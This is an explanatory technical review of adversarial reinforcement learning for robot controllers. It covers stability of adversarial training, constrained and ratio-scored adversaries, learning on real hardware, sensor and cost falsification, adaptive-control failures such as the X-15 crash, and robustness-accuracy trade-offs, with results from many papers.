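All of these tests were simulations of linear systems. One NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that "globally linear dynamics are rare in practice" and asked why anyone who knows the system's equations wouldn't use classical robust control. Another wrote that engineers almost never use linear-quadratic controllers of this kind. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the meta-reviewer counted the discovery of the instabilities as a significant part of the contribution.

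The objection weakens the guarantee much more than it weakens the warning. Most robots behave almost linearly near a balanced pose, so an attack that destabilises the linear approximation also drives the real robot away from that pose. If alternating training can fail on a single variable with perfect gradients, nobody should assume that it is stable on a humanoid. The guarantee is harder to extend to real robots, because the adversary's push can represent the error of a linear approximation only while that error stays within what the controller tolerates. When a robot falls, the error soon exceeds that limit.

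A later paper, *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026), avoids the need to know the plant's equations by estimating a linear plant from data while the game is running. At each stage, the method accepts only models for which it can compute a stabilising pair of policies. It assumes that the recorded motion is varied enough to show how the plant behaves, and its tests are numerical simulations.

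*Off-policy Reinforcement Learning for H∞ Control Design* (Luo, Wu and Huang, 2013) had already presented a method that avoids applying the worst disturbance. Earlier methods had to apply the disturbance they were evaluating, which Luo and colleagues considered "usually impractical for most of real systems". Their method learns the solution of the game from data recorded under other commands and disturbances. It also works for nonlinear plants, but the designer has to know how commands and disturbances enter the plant, and the data must include a measurement of the disturbance. They tested it on simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a mechanical actuator. A real plant trained this way would face only the disturbances its operators were willing to apply while collecting data.

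### Limiting the response to a disturbance

For neural-network controllers, an exact search for the worst attack is out of reach. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, instead add a stability condition to the training of both sides. It resembles an energy balance. A function F measures how much disturbance the system has stored, and the condition is

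> E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½ ( λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖ )

where s and s′ are the current and next states, w is the disturbance, r is the signal that measures performance and λ sets the permitted response. When the steps of a run are added up, the intermediate values of F cancel. What remains is a limit on the total response: at most λ² times the total disturbance, plus an allowance for the starting state.

The first example satisfies a condition of the same form. With γ = 4 and F = 2.35x², the stored amount F can rise by at most 16w² − x² per step, so it must fall whenever the adversary does not push.

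During training, violating the condition lowers the objective of both policies, so the controller learns to absorb disturbances and the adversary gains less from attacks that make the loop unstable. Because this is only a penalty, updates can still violate the condition. The theory also requires that F is never negative, but the algorithm fits F to estimates of how much better a command did than average, which can be negative. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

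In simulation, Zhai and colleagues trained controllers at one body mass and tested them on 100 combinations of changed masses. They counted the combinations in which a controller failed less than 2% of the time.

| Task | No adversary | Adversary without the constraint | Adversary with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59 | 73 | 77 |
| Double pendulum | 36 | 41 | 44 |
| Two-legged runner | 67 | 83 | 87 |
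| One-legged hopper | 15 | 20 | 38 |

The gain is large for the hopper and small elsewhere. A second experiment tested stability more directly by raising the cap on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, training with the constraint coped with stronger adversaries than training without it, which broke down beyond a certain force. Changing the cap had little effect on the runner, and results for the hopper fluctuated with or without the constraint.

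Zhai and colleagues tested this method on hardware only after training had finished, when they flew the controller on a real quadcopter over racing gates with payloads of up to 99 grams. Its average error was lower than that of a conventional PID controller in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but higher in yaw (0.072 against 0.051). No adversary attacked the real quadcopter during learning, so the flights provide no evidence that the constraint would keep training on hardware stable under attack. They also don't isolate the constraint's effect on the finished controller, because they included no comparison with a controller trained against an unconstrained adversary.

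### Scoring the adversary by a ratio

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee drop the adjustable weight from their earlier method. They score the adversary by the cost it causes, divided by the squared force it uses:

> J = E[ Σ discounted cost ] / E[ Σ discounted ‖w‖² ]

Taking the logarithm turns the ratio of cost to squared force into a difference, so the adversary gains from a stronger push only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared force. In a linear loop that starts at rest, doubling every push doubles every deviation. Cost and squared force then both quadruple and the ratio stays the same, so the adversary has to time its pushes better to gain anything.

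When the loop doesn't start at rest, the ratio can be highest for an adversary that barely pushes. In the first example, an adversary with w = ℓx has a ratio of x²/(ℓx)², or 1/ℓ², which grows as ℓ shrinks towards zero. Lee and Lee's algorithm avoids this extreme by adding 1 to the size of each total before dividing by it in the update. When both totals are far below 1, the update is much like that of an ordinary game in which squared force has a weight of 1. Lee and Lee present the ratio as an analogy with H-infinity control and don't formally claim that it makes the controller robust.

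The method was compared with six others on two simulated pendulums, with 20 training runs for each method. With the new method, the double pendulum never fell under constant test forces of up to 2. At a force of 4 it fell in 8% of trials, compared with 54–100% for the five main alternatives. At 6, beyond the training cap, it fell in 78% of trials, compared with 87–100% for the others. Training with random pushes also helped, but less. At a force of 2, it gave an average cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for training with the ratio.

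The method had no clear advantage on the single pendulum. Its cost without any disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for ordinary alternating adversarial training. Lee and Lee suggest that the benefit grows with the damage an unregulated adversary would do, and a single pendulum recovers easily. The results fit that explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The tests also used constant forces, so they don't show how the controllers would cope with an adversary that adapts to them. Lee and Lee ran no hardware tests.

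### Easing off near a fall

The attack w = 0.35x pushes hardest when the deviation is already large. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite rule on a simulated two-legged runner in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They defined risk by physical signs of trouble, such as a low torso, and lowered the adversary's reward in risky states. The adversary then attacked less in those states and kept its full strength elsewhere.

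Across five training runs, this produced returns that were higher and varied less than those with an adversary that ignored risk. Attacking harder in risky states severely destabilised the training. With an unregulated adversary, the robot spent much of its time low, tilted and almost motionless, where it had little to learn. So in this experiment the robot also learned little from the attacks most likely to make it fall, which removes one reason for allowing them on a real machine.

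*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the attack for each state and command so that the controller can still close a chosen fraction of the gap between the worst-case return and the normal return. The attack can therefore be stronger where the robot has more room to recover. The limit depends on the critic's estimates, which can be badly wrong early in training.

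### Why a simulator forgives instability

In Lee and Lee's double-pendulum task, a fall adds a one-time penalty of 10 to the cost and ends the episode, so an unstable controller wastes only some computation. Without resets, instability would stop the learning, because a deviation that grows without limit leaves no finite cost to reduce. Zhang and colleagues warn that on a real system the consequences of instability can be "catastrophic and irreversible".

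A loss of stability can quickly become irreversible when the motor's strength is limited. In the first example, if the controller's command can't exceed 1 in either direction, the plant's own growth of 0.1x is larger than the strongest correction once the deviation passes 10, so the pole falls even if the adversary stops. With w = 0.35x and a starting deviation of 1, the motor reaches its limit at step 19 and the deviation passes 10 at step 28, which is 1.4 seconds into the attack at twenty commands a second. An operator who waits until the lean looks dangerous may switch off the adversary too late.

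One method in this group, *LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), has trained a real robot. It used less than two hours of real-world data, and no simulator, to teach a four-legged robot a gait that responds to outside forces. The disturbances were virtual forces fed into the robot's control software, and the algorithm adjusted their strength automatically. Kobayashi warns that fully adversarial learning would carry a high risk of malfunction. The experiment shows that a restrained adversary can be practical on a real machine. It doesn't guarantee stability, because the algorithm limits how much the disturbances worsen the robot's predictions of its own motion, and a robot can predict a fall accurately without being able to prevent it.

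## Why does learning on real hardware go wrong, and what does an attack add?

Practising a task can make a robot worse at it, even without an attack. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three real machines, which tested when practice helps. A Franka robot arm had to find a cube with a camera, grasp it and lift it. A four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to walk at speeds set by a joystick. A remote-controlled race car had to park at a set point as quickly as possible.

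All three machines started with policies trained in simulation and did worse in reality. The arm reached the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car overshot its goal. The cause was the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real machine respond to the same commands. The machines then continued training on the real hardware, but with common default settings, none of them improved. With better settings, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after roughly ten minutes of training, including resets.

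### The downward spiral

Suppose the simulated car's tyres grip well, so its critic has learned that braking late earns a high return. On a real floor the car slides, so the critic's estimate for late braking is too high, even at positions and speeds that were common in simulation. The next policy update favours the commands with the highest estimates, including the overestimated ones. The car then slides past its goal into positions it rarely visited in simulation. The critic's errors are larger there because it has little data, and the next policy update relies on those estimates too. As and colleagues call this a "downward spiral".

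The critic overrates some commands and underrates others, and policy updates favour the ones it overrates. If five commands are all worth 10 and the critic rates them 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, the update favours the one rated 13. Trying that command would correct the mistake, because the robot would receive only 10. However, the learner can change its policy many times before the robot moves again. For example, As and colleagues made 1,250 critic updates per episode. If a learner updates its policy after each critic update, the policy changes 1,250 times between trials.

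The most direct evidence of the spiral came from a simulated car with slightly altered dynamics. As the standard learner's performance fell, its critic came to overestimate returns across much of the new data. With the better settings, most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero.

### How far a policy update can go wrong

For any policy and any stock of data, there is a point at which the critic would settle if it kept training. Each new batch of data moves that point, and so does each change of policy. Let *e* be the distance between the critic's parameters and the settled ones, and suppose every critic update shrinks this distance by at least a factor *q*, which is below 1. After M critic updates, the policy update is distorted by at most

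> ‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ β · ‖C‖ · qᴹ · ‖e‖

θ is the policy's parameters after the update, and θ* is what they would have been with a settled critic. The learning rate β sets the size of the policy's steps, and C measures how strongly the critic's parameters affect those steps. The distortion is therefore at most the product of β, C and the critic's remaining error.

If q is 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error and 20 updates leave 12%. As and colleagues made 20 critic updates for every policy update. They also lowered the policy's learning rate, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in their simulated comparisons. With q at 0.9, the two changes together would make the bound about 220 times smaller. On all three real machines, learning succeeded with slower policy updates and failed without them. In simulation, they also replaced the arm's cube with a soft ball and made the floor more slippery for walking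 robots. Learning again became more stable as M rose.

Two other remedies reduce *e* itself. One is to mix old data with new, starting with equal amounts and gradually phasing out the old. Even simulator data helped, although the simulated floor differed from the real one, because it kept the critic's target from changing abruptly. The other is a warm start, in which the robot collects data with its original policy before learning begins. Five warm-start episodes helped the Go1 and the car, while the arm learned well without them.

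The bound is a local approximation, and it compares the critic only with a settled critic, which may be wrong about states that the data don't cover. The experiments are better evidence than the bound, though each had only three repetitions. People reset the robots and looked after safety throughout, so the experiments don't show that learning would be stable without supervision.

### What an adversary would add

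As and colleagues did not use an adversary, so extending their analysis to attacks is inference.

For the controller, an adversary is part of the dynamics. When the adversary switches from pushing left to pushing right, the same command in the same posture has a different result. Moving from simulation to hardware changes the dynamics once. An adversary that learns changes them again in every round, and each change can increase *e* before the critic has recovered from the previous one.

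This makes the remedies less effective or makes them take more time and work. Retained data describe an earlier adversary's pushes. The real machine stayed roughly the same for As and colleagues, so they could phase out their simulator data, but against a learning adversary even this round's data will soon be out of date. A warm start would have to be repeated whenever the adversary changed. If each one took five episodes of the race car, or about 21 seconds, then 500 rounds, the number Pinto and colleagues used for their walker, would require nearly three hours of driving under attack while the policy learns nothing, and 2,500 resets by hand.

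Slow policy updates should still help, and they fit the double loop of Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary finds its best attack before the policy takes its next small step. But the critic must also keep up with the adversary. With 20 critic updates per adversary update and 20 adversary updates per policy update, each policy update would need 400 critic updates. A computer can do those quickly from stored data, but measuring what the latest adversary does to the robot requires new trials.

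An adversary also affects which states the robot visits. A controller often does worst in states it has rarely encountered, so the adversary is likely to learn to push the robot into them. The critic's estimates are least reliable in those states, and the downward spiral begins there.

The same attacks also supply the missing data. If the adversary keeps forcing the robot into one awkward posture, the critic should learn the value of that posture. Whether the attacks worsen the spiral or correct it probably depends on whether the critic learns faster than the adversary changes them.

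### Learning from false readings

When someone shoves a robot and it falls, the data accurately record what happened, but falsified sensor readings put errors into the data itself. A controller that is still learning during such an attack may learn the wrong behavior and retain it after the attack ends, whereas one that has finished training will have the same policy as before.

The one-variable loop from the previous section gives a simple example. The deviation follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), but the controller now sees x + n, where n is a random falsification unrelated to x, and commands u = −k(x + n). The gain that minimises the average squared deviation at the next step is

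> k = 1.1 × var(x) / ( var(x) + var(n) )

With true readings, the best gain k is 1.1, and the controller removes the whole deviation in one step. If the false part of the readings varies as much as the true part, the best gain falls to 0.55. The lower gain helps during the attack, when a strong correction would often respond to a lean that isn't there. Once the readings are true again, the controller corrects too weakly, and its margin against a pushing adversary is 0.45 instead of 1.0.

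Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, measured such lasting damage in simulation. Their adversary added random errors to the readings during some stretches of training but did not change the rewards. They tested the learned policies without an attack. A learner with a single policy reached 47% of the return it achieved after clean training when attacked and clean stretches each averaged 200 steps, and 79% when they each averaged two steps.

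Half of the training was under attack in both cases, so the amount of false data can't explain the difference. Havens and colleagues suggest that fast switching blends the two conditions into one that a single policy can handle. When each condition lasts for a long stretch, the policy has to compromise between two different problems and may solve neither.

One proposed remedy is to train two policies, one for clean readings and one for false ones, and switch between them. With a selector that was always given the correct attack status, returns in the clean test rose to 99% and 95%. A more realistic selector had to infer the status by comparing the rewards it received with the expected rewards. It learned to choose correctly with few exceptions on a simulated pole-balancing task, but it can detect an attack only after a lower reward than expected, by which time a walking robot might have started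 to fall.

In deliberate adversarial training, the trainer controls the attack and can label every record as clean or attacked. These labels provide a perfect selector with no extra work during training, but they are not available once the controller is in use.

### Learning from false costs

In the experiments by Havens and colleagues, the rewards stayed correct, which is harder to guarantee on hardware. In *DayDreamer*, the reward depended on the robot's orientation and joint angles, which a real robot has to measure. If an adversary falsified the orientation signal before the computer calculated the reward, a robot lying on its back could earn reward for being upright.

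Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, studied how false scores of this kind affect a learner that minimises a cost. In their numerical example, a vehicle moving in three dimensions is supposed to stop at a target point. The learner worked from 400 recorded steps, and the attacker changed only the recorded costs, by 2.3% overall. The resulting controller steered the vehicle to a different point, which Huang and Zhu describe as dangerous, and held it there. A second learner, which received false costs while operating, learned nearly the same controller over about 20 policy updates.

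The controller has the form u = Kx + k. The matrix K determines how quickly deviations die out, and the offset k determines where the vehicle comes to rest. In the first experiment, the attack changed only k, so the corrupted controller was as stable as the correct one, and a stability test would not have detected the problem. The learner's own score would not have revealed it either, because the attacker had falsified that score.

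Huang and Zhu also prove some limits on the attack. When the cost formula is falsified slightly, the controller changes at most in proportion, so a small accidental error has a limited effect. The attacker also can't teach this kind of learner an unstable controller, because an unstable controller never minimises a cost of the permitted form, and can't teach it some stable controllers either. These limits hold for linear plants and learners that find the optimal controller. They don't limit how dangerous a given change is, since stopping a metre off target may be harmless in an open field but fatal beside a road.

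This attacker aims to produce a particular controller, whereas the adversary in a training run serves only to lower the return. The trainer can also prevent this kind of corruption fairly easily by calculating the reward from a copy of the readings that the adversary can't alter.

### Adaptive controllers that drifted into instability

Control engineers met a related problem decades earlier with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. By the end of the 1970s, several such designs had proofs of stability, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the system being controlled. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that every real system has fast motions that the model leaves out, such as a part flexing, and that some disturbance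 is always present.

In the designs they examined, a gain changes at a rate proportional to the product of a measured signal and the control error. Suppose a steady vibration enters both, with size *c* in the signal and *a* in the error. Although each wave averages zero, their product generally doesn't, and the gain follows

> k(t) = k(0) + ½ · a · c · cos φ · t + terms that stay bounded

where φ is the phase difference between the two waves. The gain drifts steadily in one direction until the controller excites the fast motions and the loop becomes unstable. In one simulation, the plant's output seemed to have settled into a small, steady oscillation while a gain was still drifting towards failure.

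Halving the disturbance halves both *a* and *c*, so the drift takes four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the system would still become unstable eventually, however small the disturbance. The instability caused by the adversary's gain is different because it needs pushes that grow with the deviation. A vibration of limited size can't destabilise a loop with a stable, fixed linear controller, but it can destabilise one whose controller adapts.

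The 1983 report did not accept the existing algorithms as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. In the milder journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted them where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström disputed its explanation. He argued that a constant target gives enough information to determine only one parameter, but the algorithm was adjusting two. Many pairs of values therefore fit the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller along a line of such pairs until it becomes unstable. He proposed varying the target slowly and strongly enough to determine both parameters, or stopping adaptation when the data are uninformative.

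An attack could help or harm a learner, by Åström's reasoning. Strong, varied pushes might provide information that ordinary operation lacks, while a small, persistent vibration might only cause drift. The drift formula doesn't apply directly to the robots of As and colleagues, because their policies changed between episodes rather than continuously. But a neural network has far more than two parameters, and a robot that repeats one motion provides little information to determine them.

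An adaptive controller also contributed to a fatal crash. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3, a hypersonic research aircraft, went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*). NASA (2015) traces the accident to a motor in an onboard experiment, which caused electrical arcing at high altitude and disturbed critical systems. The adaptive controller then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. A critical instrument also did not show which mode it was in, and ground staff did not tell the pilot about the faults they saw.

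Because so many things failed at once, the crash is weak evidence that adaptation is dangerous by itself. It does show how a fault in one component can trigger a weakness in the controller, here an oscillation, that had seemed harmless in isolation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the circumstances with a detailed model of the controller. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's analysis, warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the oscillation, which an older mathematical technique could predict.

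NASA continued to use adaptive control, adding an adaptive part to the fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket. This part strengthens the controller's response when errors become too large and weakens it at frequencies that cause trouble. In 2013, before the rocket's first launch, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 trajectories imitating the rocket's motion.

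## Can adversarial training leave the finished controller less safe?

Adversarial training can make a controller worse at its ordinary job even when the training endangers nobody. The best-known physical evidence comes from a robot that follows people. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, trained the robot's two neural networks on stored recordings and then tested them on the robot. No adversary acted on the robot while it moved, so the experiment is evidence only about harm from deploying the trained controller.

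### A robot that follows people

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A person switched it on and off with gestures. While on, it turned to face the person and kept about a metre away. One network sorted camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle". The other used the 541 distances in each lidar scan to choose one of seven commands, such as forward, stay or left backward.

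The camera network received ordinary adversarial training. A program altered each training image to confuse the network, which had to learn the correct label anyway. The attack budget was the most the program could change a pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Lechner and colleagues used budgets of 0 (standard training), 1 and 2. People can't see a change of 2 on this scale.

For the lidar network, they used a broader method they call safety-domain training, which trains the network to follow a rule across whole sets of possible scans. Here the rule forbade forward commands when a scan showed something close ahead. At level 1, the rule applied only if three neighbouring beams measured less than 20 cm. At level 2, one beam was enough. Level 3 extended the rule to scans in which the other beams measured up to 4 metres instead of 3. The method calculates an upper limit on the network's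 error over each set, so it can guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule.

Each network then went through seven scenarios on the real robot.

| Lidar network | Accuracy on held-back scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

| Camera network | Accuracy on held-back images | Gesture errors that switched the robot on or off |
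|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.4% | 2 |
| Budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| Budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The level 1 network failed in a narrow hallway and on a route around boxes, and the level 2 network also failed to get through a gate. With one result per scenario, the difference between five passes and four means little, but a drop from seven passes to zero, or a rise from 2 errors to 18, is much harder to explain by chance.

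The standard lidar network also had a serious weakness. Mathias Lechner and colleagues constructed a scan that showed a large object 10 cm ahead, and the network still commanded the robot to drive forward. Yet Lechner said in TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* that "we never observed the standard trained network to crash the robot".

Both facts matter because the scenarios contained no attacker and the guarantee doesn't cover hallways. The standard network is the better choice if nobody can tamper with the lidar signal, but its seven passes don't show that it can withstand tampering.

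A controller can also fail a scenario without being dangerous. TechTalks describes the safety-trained lidar network as too defensive, avoiding harmless places such as narrow hallways. This makes the robot less useful, but it may hurt nobody. The camera errors are stronger evidence of reduced safety, because a robot that switches itself on can start moving while someone is bending over it.

A few lines of ordinary code could have enforced the lidar rule without training it into the network. The code would block forward commands whenever a beam measured less than 20 cm and leave the network's behaviour on all other scans unchanged.

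### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, using a threshold above which an error counts as serious:

- A **transient error** is a serious error on a single input, while the network handles all very similar inputs well. One camera frame out of many might read as "enable".
- A **systematic error** is a serious error on every input, as when a controller always steers too far left.
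- A **conditional error** is an average error above the threshold within one group of inputs and below it everywhere else. A robot might fail only in tight spaces.

Two networks with the same error rate can behave very differently. If each is wrong 5% of the time, one may make scattered mistakes that the next command corrects, while the other makes all its mistakes in a row and crashes the robot.

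Lechner and colleagues classed the camera network's errors as transient because they were spread across the scenarios. Such errors would often be harmless in steering, but here an error on a single image could switch the robot's mode. The lidar errors were conditional, since the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, on scans close to those that the rule covered.

### What the theorem proves

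The paper also offers a theorem about where errors end up. Safety-domain training stops only when the worst error on any protected input has fallen to a chosen limit δ. The theorem then states that

> average error on protected inputs ≤ δ ≤ average error on all other inputs

The first inequality follows from the stopping rule. The second requires that the network does no better on new data than on its training data, which is usually true, and that its error on the ordinary training examples is at least δ. The theorem assumes only that the *total* training error, which includes a penalty for errors on the protected sets, is at least δ. Suppose δ is 0.1, the ordinary error is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.08. The total of 0.13 meets the theorem's condition, but the proof fails because the ordinary error is below δ.

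Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show that the training made anything worse, because it compares two groups of inputs for the same network. If standard training gave an error of 0.3 on all inputs, and safety-domain training lowered it to 0.1 on protected inputs and 0.2 on the rest, the theorem would still hold even though the controller had improved everywhere.

Lechner and colleagues argue that new errors appear near the edges of the protected sets. To reach this prediction, they add the assumptions that distant inputs don't affect each other's errors and that retraining by itself doesn't change the errors. The first assumption is doubtful because a neural network uses the same weights for all inputs. The failures at levels 1 and 2 fit the prediction. At level 3, the network failed even the plainest scenario and got only 57.3% of its own training scans right, which looks more like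 a general failure to learn.

The camera network with a budget of 2 also failed to learn. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing at random among three gestures. It had become less accurate on ordinary images without becoming robust. This may be because Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of an existing network.

### What later experiments found

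A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods removed the problem. They trained 456 models with five remedies: larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, different training settings, and a method that also disturbs the network's weights during training. They ran no new trials on a physical robot.

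In a driving simulator, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network adversarially trained with a large attack budget drove safely. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. On the lidar task, larger networks were a few percentage points more accurate, but none with safety-domain training reached the 80% accuracy that seemed necessary in the earlier robot trials.

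The gesture task gave a more encouraging result. Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images to imitate real use and measured accuracy under attack on the older held-out images.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, with disturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

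Adversarial training made the large network much more robust with no visible loss of ordinary accuracy. Ordinary accuracy rose by three points, but that is within the variation between training runs, so the gain may not be real. The small network with standard training was still the most accurate on the new images, making about half as many errors as the robust one. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvements by an order of magnitude, but that conclusion fits the driving and lidar results better than the results in this table.

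*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reversal on a physical robot. It studies vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The method also trains on stored data. It adds worst-case changes to images and movements but keeps the ordinary training objective.

In simulation, the robust model succeeded 95.5% of the time without disturbances, compared with 96.0% for the original model. Averaged over 17 kinds of disturbance, its success rate was 76.6%, compared with 62.6% for the original. On a real robot arm, both models succeeded in every undisturbed trial. When each had learned one task from 25 demonstrations and was tested with disturbances, the robust model succeeded 92.5% of the time and the original 37.5%.

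This is good evidence that robustness training doesn't have to ruin a real robot's ordinary performance. But the undisturbed tasks were easy enough for every model to score 100%, so a small loss wouldn't have shown up. The disturbances were mostly things like image noise, changed lighting and miscalibrated motors, which are milder than an attack computed against the network. Guo and colleagues also didn't test external forces on the real arm, because those forces could damage it.

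*STRONG-VLA* (2026) reports mixed results from another real arm. After robustness training, success without disturbances fell from 8 to 6 out of 10 on putting a cube on a plate and stayed at 10 out of 10 on putting a carrot in a bowl. When irrelevant text preceded the instruction, success rose from 0 to 10 out of 10 on the carrot task, but only from 1 to 2 on the cube task. The drop from 8 to 6 could easily be chance.

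### Why guarding against the worst case has a cost

These experiments don't show whether the loss of performance is unavoidable. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* answers this mathematically for linear systems. An ordinary linear-quadratic controller minimises the average of squared deviation plus squared motor effort under random noise. It is already the best controller by that measure, so one that differs from it to resist an adversary must perform worse when there is no adversary.

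The one-variable loop from earlier shows how much. Let x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) plus random noise of variance 1, with u = −kx. If k* is the best ordinary gain, then another gain k costs extra by

> V × (1 + P) × (k − k*)²

where V is the average squared deviation under the new gain and P, about 1.77, is the lowest possible average cost. Because the difference in gain is squared, small precautions are cheap and large ones are expensive.

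| Controller | Gain k | Average cost under random noise | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for random noise | 0.70 | 1.77 | 2.03 |
| Moderate guard (γ = 2) | 0.87 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| Strongest guard | 1.10 | 2.21 | 1.49 |

The last column is the loop's H-infinity norm, with motor effort counted as part of the output. As before, γ is the weight on the adversary's effort. The moderate guard reduces worst-case amplification by 15% and raises the ordinary cost by 5%. The strongest guard reduces amplification by 27% but raises the ordinary cost by 25%, because the controller uses more effort correcting harmless noise.

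The paper's upper bound on the extra cost grows when the system is hard to control, meaning the motors have little influence over some part of its motion. In its numerical example, the motor acts only on the system's speed, which then changes its position. The less the speed changed the position at each step, the wider the cost gap between the ordinary and guarded controllers. A lower bound shows that the extra cost must also be large when disturbances can easily move the system under its ordinary controller. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ once γ is large, so doubling γ then cuts the extra cost to about a sixteenth.

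*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) finds that when a controller can't measure the whole state, poor sensing and poor control compound each other's effect on performance.

A guarded controller can also lose little performance. In a simulation of a Boeing 747's pitching motion, the guarded controller did about as well as the ordinary one under random noise. When the noise had a slowly varying average, like a shifting wind, the guarded controller did better than the ordinary one and two other robust designs.

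This analysis concerns disturbances that move the physical system and so change what the controller should do. Attacks on sensor readings can be different, because an invisible change to a camera image, for example, doesn't change the gesture the person is making. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that if false readings never change which action is best, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack. By this reasoning, the camera network's loss in the 2021 experiment was not inherent in its task. The large vision transformer's results also suggest this.

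### Was the attack budget at fault?

Defenders of adversarial training can argue that the method is sound and the trainers chose bad attack budgets. The camera results partly support this, since training with a budget of 1 caused no extra consequential errors, while a budget of 2 caused many. *Keep on Going* (2025) and Shi and colleagues also report that training against simulated attacks improved humanoid and four-legged walking policies.

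The ratio score that restrains the adversary in *Taming the Adversary* also supports this reply. On the simulated double pendulum, it improved performance even without any disturbance, with an average cost of 0.08 compared with 0.91 for the best alternative. It brought no such improvement on the single pendulum.

The frequency of attacks during training also affects how well the controller performs afterward. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took simulated walking policies that had learned from stored data and trained them further while an adversary altered their motor commands. When the attacks became steadily more frequent, the one-legged hopper's score without attacks fell from 95.1 after a million steps to 76.5 after three million. A second schedule made attacks more frequent when the policy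 improved and less frequent when it got worse. With the same attack size and average frequency, the policy trained this way finished with a score of 97.5 without attacks and a slightly higher score under attack (81.5 against 79.1). However, its score dipped to 75.0 halfway through training, and it finished below the original policy, which had scored 111.1 without attacks.

A different explanation is that the strongest adversary makes learning too hard, whatever its budget. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of training simulated robots. The first used no adversary, and the second used one that chose the false readings expected to lower the return most. The third mixed ordinary training with training against a moderated adversary, which chose the false readings that changed the policy's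 output most.

| Simulated robot | No adversary | Strongest adversary | Moderated adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Two-legged runner | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Four-legged ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The first number in each cell is the ordinary return, and the second is the lowest return under six kinds of attack. Training against the strongest adversary cut ordinary returns by 32–72%. Training against the moderated adversary recovered most or all of that loss and also produced policies that resisted attacks better.

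Li and colleagues explain that a very strong adversary creates dead ends, where a policy is fairly robust but mediocre and no small change improves it. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies ended in one. This suggests a bad result at one budget doesn't prove the budget was too large.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the budget and the training method independently on the same robot. If the budget causes the loss in ordinary performance, some smaller budget should remove it while still protecting against realistic attacks. If the training method causes it, a larger network or a moderated adversary should remove it at the same budget. If some loss remains however well the controller is trained, and shrinks only when protection is reduced, the trade-off is inherent in the task.

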